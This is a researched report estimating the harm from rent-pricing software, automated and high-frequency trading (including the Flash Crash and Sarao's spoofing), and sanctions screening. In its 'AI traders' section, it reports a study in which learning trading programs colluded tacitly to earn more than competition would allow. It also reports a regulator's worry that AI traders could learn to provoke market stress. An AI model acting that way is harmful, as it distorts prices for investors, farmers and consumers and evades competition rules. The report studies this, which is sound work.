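In the version of their paper dated 18 February 2026, which appears to be the latest, Calder-Wang and Kim computed the markup under each model and took the difference as the overcharge. In 2019 it averaged $24.90 per flat per month, about 1.4% of the rent, so the competitive rent would have been roughly $1,773. Across 4.2 million flats, that comes to $105 million a month. They put the yearly total at about $1.5 billion, but twelve months at that rate add up to $1.26 billion.

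Six days later, their slides gave $53 a month. The paper also contains this figure, but only under the assumption that all of RealPage's customers, including those who use LRO, set prices jointly. A larger group keeps more of the tenants who leave any one building, so its markup is higher. The test on the merged company didn't support that assumption with statistical confidence, so $25 is the better-supported figure for 2019.

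In 2024 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated the overcharge at $70 a month, or 4% of rent, and $3.8 billion in total for 2023. The council assumed, based on an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, that users of the same program coordinated, and estimated only how much that would cost renters.

| Monthly overcharge per flat | Rents used | Who prices as one | Support for coordination |
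|---|---|---|---|
| $25 (Calder-Wang and Kim, paper) | Ten cities, 2019 | Users of the same program | Conduct test favours it for 2009 to 2017 |
| $53 (Calder-Wang and Kim, slides) | Ten cities, 2019 | All RealPage customers | Conduct test inconclusive for 2018 and 2019 |
| $70 (Council of Economic Advisers) | US metropolitan areas, 2023 | Users of the same program | Assumed |

Higher rents don't explain the gap between $25 and $70, since $70 at 4% implies an average rent of about $1,750. The method explains more of it. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* uses only one average rent for each city, so it estimates the elasticity for each program's users by drawing a straight line between the elasticity for a single building, 4.79 in the earlier version of the study, and the elasticity for all rental flats together, 1.93. A program covering a fifth of a city's flats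 would have an elasticity a fifth of the way along the line, or about 4.2. The appendix then uses this elasticity to find the cost of a flat and the rent that separate landlords would charge at that cost. Calculating a new rent, instead of comparing markups at the existing rent, adds about a quarter to the estimate.

The shortcut is sensitive to the figure for all flats together, which may be too low. In the 2026 version, 79% of tenants who leave a building in the data because of its rent move to a home outside the data. If all the buildings in the data raised their rents by 1%, they should therefore lose about 79% of 3.26%, or 2.6%, of their tenants, but Calder-Wang and Kim report 1.3%. For a program covering a fifth of flats at a rent of $1,798, the shortcut gives an overcharge of about $75 using 1.3% and $24 using 2.6%. This rough check uses the 2026 numbers instead of the ones the council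 had, but it suggests that most of the difference comes from the shortcut, not from stronger evidence of coordination.

None of these estimates measures the software's whole effect on rents. Calder-Wang and Kim found that non-users' markups were about 50% too high to maximize their own profit from 2009 to 2011 and more than 20% too low afterwards. Users therefore gained from adjusting prices faster as well as from any coordination. In Seattle in 2009, users' tenants paid less than tenants of landlords without the software, despite a small overcharge from coordination. By 2019 they paid more, because of both faster price adjustment and coordination. The $25 counts only the coordination effect, which is the difference between what tenants paid and what they would have paid if the same software had priced each building separately.

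### Two objections

The conduct test assumes that landlords already know the demand for their flats. But RealPage pooled data from its customers, and landlords who all learn that demand is strong may all raise rents, even if each cares only about its own profit. The test could then indicate coordination when landlords were only responding to shared information.

Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a method that allows for landlords having better information. They use Bayes correlated equilibrium, which covers every outcome that self-interested sellers could reach, whatever information each of them held (*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, 2026). They find the range of costs at which competing landlords might have charged the observed rents, rather than a single cost for each flat. Rents that no such cost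 could explain would require something more, such as landlords punishing those who cut their prices. The draft is preliminary, so it is still unclear how much of the $25 better information could explain.

The results for LRO are some evidence against shared information as the full explanation. The Justice Department, which sued RealPage in 2024, acknowledged that LRO did not need as much private data from competitors as RealPage's original program did, yet the test favoured coordination among LRO's users as well. LRO's smaller need for private data also makes it less clear how it would have coordinated its users.

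The other objection is that coordination adds little to rents when buildings are nearly full. American apartment buildings were 94.3% full on average in February 2026. Doane and colleagues argue that a nearly full building can't take in many tenants who leave a neighbour, so the neighbour can raise rents without losing many tenants to it, whether or not the two landlords coordinate. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, modelled rents when landlords know only their own occupancy, when they know everyone's, and when they maximize their joint profit. In their model, the gain from joint pricing shrank as occupancy rose. Sharing occupancy data made competition stronger, because each landlord could cut rents when rivals had flats to fill.

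This objection concerns the size of the overcharge and is compatible with one of $25. Doane and colleagues themselves cite the study's earlier estimate of about 1.5% of rent as the best available, and contrast it with the double-digit overcharges of typical cartels. Even so, 1.4% of the rent on 4.2 million flats is more than a billion dollars a year. Calder-Wang and Kim's model includes part of the effect, since it lets costs rise steeply as buildings fill up. They leave out the value of keeping a flat free for a later tenant, which they consider small when a lease lasts a year or more.

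The claim that shared data lowers rents fits the evidence less well. If that were the main effect, software users' rents should fall and their occupancy should rise where many neighbours use the same program, but Calder-Wang and Kim found the opposite. Software users also had a larger share of empty flats than the national average suggests, with 91.6% occupied, compared with 93.6% at other buildings. Froeb and Tschantz have worked as consultants on algorithmic price-fixing cases, which doesn't refute their model but is a reason to test it independently.

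### Tenants whose landlords do not use the software

If coordination raises rents in some buildings, displaced tenants apply to landlords who don't use the software, which can raise rents there too (the umbrella effect). This harm is second-order because those landlords' tenants never deal with RealPage or its customers.

The $25 and $70 estimates both leave out the umbrella effect, in which landlords who don't use the pricing software raise their rents too. Calder-Wang and Kim held those landlords' rents fixed because they had no model of how non-users would respond. They and the Council of Economic Advisers describe their estimates as probable lower bounds because they omit this effect. The council adds that the effect should be larger where it is hard to build new homes.

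The omission could matter a great deal because there are so many non-users. American metropolitan areas have about 40.5 million rented homes, and 36.3 million of them are outside RealPage's programs. If the rents of those 36.3 million homes rose by an average of $2.90 a month, their tenants would together lose as much as the tenants of software users lose at $25 a month. The actual rise could be much smaller, since many of these homes are far from any user. Where users are common, most of the displaced demand probably goes to smaller landlords, as the 79% figure suggests. The homes outside the data include rented houses and small buildings, whose landlords are less likely to use pricing software.

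There is some indirect evidence for the effect. In an earlier version of *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim reported that during recoveries, average rents across whole markets were higher, and occupancy lower, where the software was more widespread. Those averages include non-users, so they would capture any umbrella effect, but also any other difference between the places where landlords bought the software and the places where they didn't.

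A ban on the software could provide a better test. New York has banned algorithmic pricing of rents, and RealPage is challenging the ban in court. A difference-in-differences comparison with similar cities would include the effect on tenants whose landlords did not use the software. None of the estimates above makes this comparison, because Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019 and the council's cover 2023. The result would take at least a year to appear, as leases come up for renewal. A ban also removes the software's quick response to changes in demand, so the fall in rents would overstate the overcharge in a strong market, and rents might rise in a recession.

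## Automated trading: from a market disturbance to the cost of goods

Researchers who study pricing software often have to guess which sellers used it. Futures exchanges, by contrast, record every order and trade, and the account behind each one, in an audit trail. Researchers have used such records to reconstruct the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, but they have disputed its cause for years.

### Reconstructing the Flash Crash

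A large investor's program sold 75,000 E-mini contracts that day. These are futures on the S&P 500 share index, and each was worth about $50,000 at the time. The program started selling at 2:32 p.m. New York time, according to the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

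Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, rebuilt that afternoon from the exchange's transaction records. Each entry gave the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the quantity, the time to the nearest second, a number ordering trades within the same second, and which side had started the trade by accepting an order already on the exchange. An account's purchases minus its sales up to any moment give its position, the number of contracts it holds.

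More than 15,000 accounts traded in the four days to 6 May. The records did not show what kind of trader held each one, so the researchers sorted them by behaviour. To count as an intermediary, a trader who buys and sells all day without holding much, an account had to have traded at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Its position at the end of those days had to average no more than 5% of its trading volume, and it could not stray far from that position during the day. The researchers called the 16 busiest intermediaries high-frequency traders and the others market makers. They left the day of the crash out of the sorting, so an intermediary that behaved differently on 6 May stayed in its group and the results could show the change.

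The high-frequency traders handled about a third of all trading on the earlier days, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, large sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than large buyers bought, far more than these intermediaries were willing to hold. Other traders bought most of the difference, probably while selling the shares in the index. Their trades would have spread the fall from the Chicago futures market to the stock market.

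As the price fell, the relationship between high-frequency traders' positions and price changes stayed much the same as on the earlier days, while the relationship for market makers changed. But a strategy that is harmless on a calm day can do damage in a crash. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell much further. In their 2011 draft, the researchers concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In the summary of the published version, they say only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change. Both statements can be true, but they suggest different views of how much blame the traders deserve.

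The selling program also reacted to the high-frequency traders because it aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute. Heavy volume usually means that buyers are plentiful, but in 14 seconds just before the pause, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Those trades made up about 49% of the volume, so 9% of the total would have been roughly 5,000 contracts.

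CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, defended the sale as a genuine hedge against a fall in the shares the investor owned. In a passage quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the company pointed out that the sale was 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was under way. Those figures are a poor guide to whether the sale was too large for the market, because traders who buy a contract and resell it a second later add to the volume without absorbing any of the sale.

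### Sarao's false orders

In 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao's program placed several large sell orders a few price steps above the market and moved them whenever the market moved, so hardly any led to a trade.

The criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case* (2015), says Sarao kept such orders in place from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time on the day of the crash. They made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders on the exchange, and the E-mini fell 3.6% in that time. Sarao cancelled them a minute or two before the steepest fall began. Between 1:33 and 2:45, Sarao also placed 135 other large sell orders and cancelled all but three.

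In 2016 Sarao accepted a court order finding that these actions had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. According to the summary in the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the order noted that regulators had already named such an imbalance as one cause of the crash. It did not estimate how much of the fall Sarao caused.

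Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tried to estimate how much Sarao's sell orders moved the price. They divided 34 trading days into five-second intervals and measured how the price moved after sell orders outnumbered buy orders. Sarao's program typically added 2,400 contracts to the sell side, four to seven price steps from the best price. Aldrich and colleagues estimated that this lowered the price over the next five seconds by at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is 0.01%). The price fell by about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause.

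That comparison is between five seconds of pressure and several minutes of falling prices, but Sarao's orders stayed in place for well over two hours. Even if the effect had repeated every five seconds for that whole period, it would have totaled only about 23 basis points, while the price actually fell 361. The estimate was also statistically significant only when the sample included the day of the crash, when Sarao's program was busy and the price was falling anyway.

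This is strong evidence that the false orders had little direct effect, but it comes mostly from ordinary days. A market already short of buyers may react more strongly. Aldrich and colleagues accept that other programs might have been watching for large imbalances and stopped trading when they found one, and that nobody can disprove this afterwards.

### Why the records did not settle the cause

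Neither research team had all the records. Kirilenko and colleagues could see who traded but not the orders that never led to a trade, which included nearly all of Sarao's. Aldrich and colleagues could see orders at the ten best prices on each side of the market but not who had placed them. Government investigators could match Sarao's orders to his account, but the dispute continued because an audit trail records only what traders did. To know what would have happened without Sarao or the 75,000-contract sale, an investigator would also need to know how every other trader and program would have reacted.

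Causes can also depend on one another. Suppose a large sale in a market short of buyers makes the price fall by 5%, but the price would have fallen by only 1% if the sale had been smaller or buyers more plentiful. Comparing the fall with what would have happened without each cause attributes four percentage points to each, or eight points of a five-point fall. More data would not make the two shares add up. A court may therefore find that a trader contributed to a crash without being able to say how much of the loss that trader caused.

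Even the recovery has competing explanations. It began just after the five-second pause and is often attributed to it. But Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later since about the start of the crash. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds, at which point the system began to label the reports as late. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current. It is also possible that heavy trading caused the delay and that the delay did not affect prices. The researchers describe their findings on this point as preliminary.

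### How the definition of a crash changes the verdict

Researchers can learn more from smaller crashes because there are many of them. *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events* (Desagre, Laly and colleagues, 2019) cites a count of 18,520 such crashes in American shares between January 2006 and February 2011, about 15 each trading day. In one of its examples, Apple's share price fell by 5% in 1.18 seconds and then rebounded.

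An earlier study by Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues looked for extreme price changes over fixed ten-second windows. If a share falls from $100 to $95 in one second and recovers to $98 by the tenth, comparing the first and last prices shows a fall of 2%. A fast trader who sold 1,000 shares on the way down and bought 1,000 on the way up seems to have had no net effect, although the sales deepened the fall.

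Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, instead followed unbroken runs of price changes in one direction, which show exactly when a crash starts and ends. They found no evidence that high-frequency traders trigger crashes, but found that these traders make crashes worse by trading in the same direction as the price. They conclude that the choice of method is critical and urge regulators not to draw hasty conclusions about these traders.

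Other studies disagree about what starts the crashes. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, attribute at least 60% of them mainly to single large orders. A study of 65 crashes in French shares, cited in the 2019 paper by Desagre and colleagues, attributes about 70% to high-frequency traders. The French crashes lasted 12 minutes on average, so the two studies may be describing different kinds of events. The Nasdaq data used in the 2019 paper are also incomplete, because they identify 26 specialist high-frequency firms but leave out large banks that trade in the same way.

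### When fast trading stops

Studies of crashes measure the damage that fast traders do on bad days but miss any benefit on ordinary ones. A technical fault at a major European exchange let researchers observe trading with and without the high-speed connections that fast traders use, though these traders could still use slower ones. *The Impact of High-Frequency Trading on Modern Securities Markets* (Clapham, Haferkorn and Zimmermann, 2023) compared trading in 70 leading German and French shares minute by minute. During the fault, trading volume barely changed, but liquidity, meaning how easily investors can trade without moving the price, fell substantially. The study concludes that fast trading lowers costs for all investors, including those who don't use it.

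A more severe outage in May 2023 cut off firms that stand ready to buy and sell on a European exchange. Volumes fell and trading became more expensive, according to FIA's *New paper highlights the role of liquidity providers in efficient markets* (2024). The analysis came from an association of such firms, which have an interest in the result, but its finding on trading costs agrees with that of Clapham and colleagues.

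An outage lasts only hours, so neither study can show what a market would look like if fast trading had never existed and other traders had had years to take its place. Still, an estimate of the harm from automated trading as a whole needs to subtract the everyday savings from the losses in crashes. This subtraction is unnecessary when estimating the harm from one program's sale, because the other fast traders would have been there anyway.

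### How futures prices reach goods

Futures on wheat, oil or metals can affect the cost of goods, most directly when a supply contract uses the exchange price as its benchmark. The Flash Crash could hardly have affected the cost of bread, because a share index has little to do with it.

Suppose a flour mill buys wheat at the month's average closing futures price, plus 40 cents a bushel for delivery. If trading programs push the futures price from $6.00 to $6.30 for the whole month, the mill pays 30 cents more a bushel. If a bushel makes 40 loaves and everyone along the chain passes on the full increase, each loaf costs three quarters of a cent more.

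Wider price swings also make hedging with futures more expensive, even if the average price stays the same. A mill that has promised a bakery flour at a fixed price can buy wheat futures to protect itself against a rise in the price of wheat. It has to leave a deposit with its broker, and the deposit grows when prices swing more widely. If the mill holds 200 contracts of 5,000 bushels each and the deposit rises by $1,000 a contract, it has to put up another $200,000. At 8% interest, that costs $16,000 over a year, or 1.6 cents a bushel.

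Farmers and manufacturers also use futures prices as information. A pig farmer who sees expensive maize futures may raise fewer pigs. If the price was wrong, pork will still be scarcer months later, even if maize has returned to its proper price. The timing of a price error matters as much as its size, because a false price does the most harm in the weeks when producers are making decisions they can't easily reverse.

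### Why brief crashes rarely reach the shops

If the mill's wheat price jumps by 30 cents at noon and returns to normal by 12:20, the closing price and the mill's bill don't change. Even if the jump distorts one day's closing price, the monthly average rises by only 1.4 cents. That adds less than a twentieth of a cent to the cost of a loaf, which is too little for retailers to change the price of bread.

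The losses from a brief crash fall mainly on people who traded during it. In the Flash Crash, more than 20,000 trades, many of them for small investors, took place at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled those trades but let the many others at less extreme prices stand. An investor who sells at the bottom suffers a first-order harm, and the buyer gains what the investor loses.

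A distortion generally has to last for weeks or months to reach shoppers, long enough to affect average prices, contract renewals or production. Other traders have a reason to end it sooner. If the price of wheat for delivery in three months exceeds today's price by more than the cost of storage and interest, a trader can profit by buying wheat now, storing it and selling futures. These purchases raise today's price too, so the distortion spreads from futures to physical grain. They also build up stocks, which lower the price when the traders sell them. Event studies tend to miss gradual distortions, so an analyst who suspects one can look for unusually large stocks instead, although these may be hard to find if people buy nearly as much wheat as before at the higher price.

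### Financial investors and commodity prices

The closest evidence on lasting distortions concerns index investors, who put money into a fixed basket of commodities. This investment grew sharply from about 2004, and critics blamed it for part of the rise in food and oil prices.

In *Effects of Index-Fund Investing on Commodity Futures Prices* (2015), James Hamilton and Jing Cynthia Wu tested whether index investors' positions in agricultural futures helped predict later returns, as they should if the investors' purchases moved prices. They found no evidence that the positions did. Brian Henderson, Neil Pearson and Li Wang found an effect on prices in *New Evidence on the Financialization of Commodity Markets* (2015), which studies notes that banks sell to investors, with a value tied to a commodity's price. The banks buy futures to protect themselves when they sell these notes, whatever they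 expect the price to do. Futures prices rose when banks made these purchases and fell when they reversed them.

The two findings are compatible. Henderson and colleagues looked at particular purchases around known dates, while Hamilton and Wu looked for a steady influence over years. A purchase can move a price briefly without explaining a long rise in the cost of food.

In *The Economic Impact of Index Investing* (2019), Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Ringgenberg and David Sovich compared firms that used commodities in the main indices with firms that used other commodities, before and after index investment took off. Afterward, firms that used index commodities made worse production decisions and earned 40% lower profits. The researchers argue that index money made futures prices less informative, so firms that relied on those prices planned badly.

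A small rise in costs can cause a 40% fall in profits. A firm with sales of $100 and costs of $90 loses 40% of its profit if its costs rise by $4. The comparison also assumes that the two groups of firms would otherwise have fared similarly. Index commodities are among the most heavily traded, and demand from China rose quickly in the same years, so their users might have faced higher costs even without index investors. Lower profits also do not measure what households lost, because they reflect the costs that firms did not pass on.

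These studies measure the effect of all financial investors, not of algorithms specifically. A pension fund that puts money into wheat futures affects the price whether a person or a program places the orders. To isolate the effect of algorithms, a researcher would have to compare the same investment with and without automation.

### AI traders

Most evidence on AI traders comes from models. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several well-informed traders use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that some pricing programs use. Such traders normally compete to profit from what they know, and their orders push the price towards the asset's true value. The simulated programs learned to trade more cautiously and earned more than they would have by competing, although they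 did not communicate and nobody had designed them to cooperate.

This happened in two ways. When prices were not too noisy, a program could infer from a large price move that another had traded aggressively, and respond by trading aggressively itself. The threat of this response kept them all cautious. In noisier markets, the programs sometimes lost money on aggressive trades through bad luck, stopped making them and never learned that they would usually have been profitable. All of them made the same mistake, so none took advantage of the others' caution. Rules against communication between trading firms would not prevent either outcome.

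If programs in a real wheat market behaved like this, the futures price would contain less information, and farmers and mills would have a less reliable guide for planning. Brogaard and colleagues think index investment hurt firms in the same way. But Dou and colleagues modelled a financial market with no mills or shoppers, so their results do not include a price rise that could be traced through a supply chain.

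In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, considered whether trading programs might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. It also warned that firms relying on the same few AI models could take similar positions and all sell at once. The committee did not estimate any loss to consumers.

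Measuring such a loss would require a distortion in a commodity's price that outlasted the contracts tied to it, and records that show which orders came from learning programs. Audit trails can identify the account behind an order, but the account holder's name does not show whether the program learned its strategy or followed fixed rules.

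## Automated sanctions screening: from a list match to missing goods

Banks rarely share records of the payments their screening software stops, so researchers lack the kind of audit trail a futures exchange keeps. Studies of sanctions start instead with later effects, such as firms losing their banking links, buyers no longer ordering metal and aid arriving late. An analyst has to know how screening works before judging the software's part in these losses.

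### From a name to a refused payment

When a government adds a person, firm or ship to its sanctions list, banks load the entry into their screening software. The software scores how closely each name or address on a payment or customer file resembles the entry, usually from 0 to 100, and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold the bank has chosen. An analyst then checks other details, such as a date of birth, and releases the payment if the match is false. If the match is true, the bank freezes the money or sends it back.

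Many systems score the similarity of two names by counting edits, the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested such methods at the Federal Reserve on names from the American sanctions list, including Havin Bank Limited. Shortening "Limited" to "Ltd" takes four edits in a name of 18 characters, so the same bank scores 78 out of 100. An unrelated firm called Haven Bank Limited would be one edit away and score 94. With a threshold of 80, this method would flag the unrelated firm and miss the sanctioned bank. Systems can expand common abbreviations before comparing names, but a threshold low enough to catch misspellings also flags many innocent firms.

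Matching names is not enough to comply with American law. Under the "50 Percent Rule", administered by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), Americans must also refuse business with any company that is at least half owned by listed persons, even if the company itself is not listed. Since OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), the stakes of all listed owners are added together, so a company is off limits if two listed people each own 25% of it. The rule also applies through layers of ownership. If a listed person owns half of a holding company that owns half of a shipping line, the shipping line is off limits, although the person's indirect share of it is only a quarter. Software can apply the rule only if the bank has reliable ownership data.

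OFAC sometimes blocks entities even when listed people own less than 50% of them. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it treated an American trust as blocked because a listed person could direct the trust, despite not owning half of it. The firm thinks this approach and OFAC's newer guidance on sham transactions are in tension with the 50 Percent Rule. A cautious bank therefore has a reason to refuse companies below the 50% threshold too.

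### Why nearly all alerts are false

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 10 are prohibited. Its software flags all 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so the bank's analysts receive about 10,000 false alerts and 10 true ones. About 999 of every 1,000 alerts are false, even though the software correctly clears 99% of lawful payments, because almost all payments are lawful. Kim and Yang, in *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening*, put the rate of false positives in real screening at more than 90%.

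If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the invented bank's analysts need about 1,670 hours. If they are too cautious and refuse 2% of the flagged lawful payments, they turn away 200 of them while stopping 10 prohibited ones. The other 9,800 lawful payments go through late. A delay can also harm people further along the supply chain, for instance if a seller won't ship goods until the money arrives.

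Better software could reduce these costs. Allen and Hatfield compared large language models with the usual scoring methods on 2,756 pairs of names or addresses. On average, the models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best of the usual methods and found 11% more true matches. But they were more than ten thousand times slower, so Allen and Hatfield suggest using them only for doubtful cases.

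Cutting false alerts by 92% would leave the invented bank with about 800 of them. Nearly 99% of alerts would still be false, but analysts could check them all in 135 hours. The gain at a real bank could be quite different, because half the pairs in the test were true matches and none involved the names of individuals.

### Why firms refuse lawful business

Overcompliance means refusing lawful business to avoid any risk of breaching sanctions. Banks do this because they can lose far more on a prohibited payment than they earn on a lawful one. Suppose a bank earns $20 on a payment and expects a $5 million fine if the payment turns out to be prohibited. Accepting the payment makes sense only if the chance that it is prohibited is below 1 in 250,000. An analyst who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 will refuse it, because the average loss would be $50, even though 99,999 of every 100,000 such payments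 are lawful. The bank has no reason to count the losses of the supplier who isn't paid or the customers who run short.

Actual fines have been much larger. Gordon (2025) notes in *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex* that American agencies collected more than $15 billion from financial institutions in the years before the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, including $8.9 billion from the French bank BNP Paribas. Compliance officers face a similar imbalance, because recommending a payment that later proves illegal puts them at personal and professional risk, and they have little to gain from approving a lawful one.

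Good faith may not protect a firm either. Verdier's *Sanctions Overcompliance* describes how the US Department of Commerce fined FedEx for delivering packages that contained restricted goods. FedEx objected that it carries millions of packages a day without knowing what is in them. In 2022 an appeals court accepted the department's reading of the law, which makes a carrier liable even if it did not know about the restricted goods. For some carriers, leaving a market may be the only practical way to control that risk, and thousands of lawful packages would go undelivered.

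Some companies exclude whole countries. Gordon describes an American payments company whose terms of service list 30 "sanctioned" countries and regions, and another that bars 42. Only seven of the territories on each list are under comprehensive American sanctions. Both companies exclude Ethiopia, a country of 120 million people, where the American list names three individuals and two entities. Gordon suspects that many such rules come from misreading the law, though some companies may have decided that small markets aren't worth the legal work. Once a company writes such a rule into its software, it applies to every customer.

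Verdier considers overcompliance a rational response to uncertain rules, and adds that governments have reasons to keep the rules uncertain because clearer ones may help people evade them. On this view, a high rate of refusals does not prove that sanctions policy has failed, but the harm to innocent third parties is a reason to make some kinds of business easier.

European regulators now treat both false alerts and missed matches as faults. In guidelines that took effect at the end of 2025, the European Banking Authority tells banks to make screening "neither too sensitive" nor "insufficiently sensitive", as quoted by AML Analytics (2026), which tests screening systems. This gives banks a reason to cut false alerts, but they probably still fear a missed match more.

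### Exporters cut off from foreign banks

The most detailed measurements of how such caution harms other firms concern correspondent banks. When a Bosnian firm exports to a German customer, its small local bank usually has no account with the customer's bank. The local bank relies on a larger international bank, its correspondent, to pass payments between them. Correspondents also provide letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a seller once the goods have shipped.

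Many correspondent banks cut off smaller banks after BNP Paribas was fined in June 2014 for breaching American sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran. Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (*Broken Relationships*, 2023) asked 91 local banks in 28 economies why. The most common answer, from 37%, was that the business no longer justified the cost of the extra checks on customers. Another 32% pointed to stricter enforcement of rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, and only 3% to lower demand from their own customers.

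The researchers then measured the effect on exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. Their surveys showed when each of 23 local banks had lost correspondent banks. They counted an exporter as affected once any bank with a branch in its village, town or city had lost a correspondent. They paired each affected exporter with one in an unaffected place, in the same country and industry, with similar exports, assets and productivity. This gave them 23,751 firms in 706 places, which they compared using a difference-in-differences method suited to places affected in different years.

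Affected firms were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than their counterparts in the year of the loss, and 35.2 points less likely after four years. Two years after the loss, their export revenue was 53.2% lower, an average that includes firms that had stopped exporting. Domestic sales made up for only part of this, so total revenue fell. Employment was 3.3% lower within a year and 11.8% lower after four years. These are second-order harms because neither the exporters nor their workers had dealt with the correspondent banks.

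The long-run figures depend heavily on how the researchers define an affected firm. In a later column, republished by IPP Media as *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), Borchert and De Haas compared firms by whether their own main bank had lost a correspondent. The chance of exporting fell by 5.2 percentage points at first, slightly more than in the comparison by town. After four years it had fallen by only 19.8 points, and export revenue was 57% lower. The comparison by town includes firms whose own bank was unaffected, while records of a firm's main bank exist mostly for larger firms. Estimates for later years also rest on fewer firms. In the 2023 paper's comparison by main bank, the number of affected firms fell from 5,441 in the first year to 1,422 four years later.

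The version of *Broken Relationships* forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies* (Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues) reports that small and medium-sized firms suffered most and that some closed.

The comparison group also suffered some harm. In the 2023 paper, exporters in unaffected towns became slightly less likely to export when more firms in their industry had lost correspondents elsewhere, possibly because foreign buyers moved all their orders to another country. The researchers conclude that ignoring such effects makes the direct harm look smaller than it was.

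They also looked at imports, which bear more directly on missing goods. Among 17 countries in emerging Europe, export growth fell by 8 percentage points more in those that lost more correspondents than in the others in the year after the BNP Paribas fine, and import growth fell by 24 points more. The researchers consider this country-level comparison less clean than the one between firms. The dollar was also rising at the time, which can lower imports priced in dollars, and they could adjust for it only roughly.

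Banks have continued to withdraw. In Global Trade Review's *The new iron curtain*, Brod-Ohana of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development says Armenian banks were hard hit over the previous two years.

### Rusal and the price of aluminium

On 6 April 2018 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Rusal, the world's second-largest aluminium producer, and its main owner, Oleg Deripaska. Engineering News' *Trump sanction hammer tested as US retreats from Rusal penalty* reports that aluminium prices rose by as much as 20% in the first week. According to *American sanctions affecting Russian firms* (2018), from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, the price spiked by about a third. By late May it was only about 15% higher than at the start of April.

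The estimated effect could therefore be 15%, 20% or 33%, depending on when the event window ends. The window also affects how sure an analyst can be that the rise wasn't chance. Suppose aluminium had the same daily standard deviation, 1.5%, as the metal in the earlier event-study example. A 20% rise over five trading days would be about six standard errors. A 15% rise over the 34 or so trading days to late May would be only 1.7 standard errors, which ordinary price movements could plausibly produce. Ending the window at the peak gives the largest figure, but an analyst who picks that date after seeing the prices will tend to overstate the effect.

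What a manufacturer paid for aluminium depended on its contract, as it did for the flour mill buying wheat. A firm that fixed its price at the peak paid about a third more, while one with a fixed price for the whole year paid nothing extra until it renewed.

Buyers also pay a regional premium on top of the exchange price for delivery in their area. These premiums rose that spring too, so the exchange price alone understates what some buyers paid. But in the United States, a 10% tariff on imported aluminium had taken effect on 23 March and also pushed up the premium. The dates are so close that a study would struggle to separate the tariff's effect from that of the sanctions.

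Later in April, the Treasury gave Rusal's customers more time to end their dealings with it, and aluminium prices fell by nearly 10%. Engineering News reports that each later extension also brought the market relief. The timing strengthens the case that the sanctions caused the rise, because a coincidental mine closure would not have ended just when the Treasury changed its terms.

The reversal is still weaker evidence than an experiment would be. BOFIT attributes the Treasury's flexibility partly to the price spike itself, and a price that has just jumped often falls back anyway. The size of the fall also does not measure the whole effect, because Rusal remained under sanctions and buyers could not be sure of supplies after the new deadline.

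Rusal stayed on the list after the extension, so screening programs would have gone on matching its name. The extension changed which dealings the law allowed, and for how long. Banks may have altered their settings to let the permitted payments through, but they would have done so because of the Treasury's decision. Rusal was also one of the world's largest aluminium producers, so nobody needed a similarity score to recognize it. The software probably added very little to the price of aluminium, even if it stopped some payments sooner than a clerk would have.

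### Listing, caution and software

In a hypothetical month, banks would normally send 1,000 payments to a country's importers. A new sanctions listing makes 20 of them illegal. The banks refuse another 130 that are still lawful, because they no longer want the risk. Their software wrongly flags ten of the remaining 850, and the senders of two of these give up and cancel their orders. Altogether, 152 payments do not arrive.

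Without the listing, all 152 would have arrived, because the banks would have had nothing to be cautious about and the software would have had no new name to match. With the listing but without the caution, about 130 more would have arrived. As in the Flash Crash, the separate effects of the causes add up to more than the total loss. To measure the software's own effect, an analyst would compare these results with those of equally cautious clerks, the second of the two counterfactuals introduced earlier.

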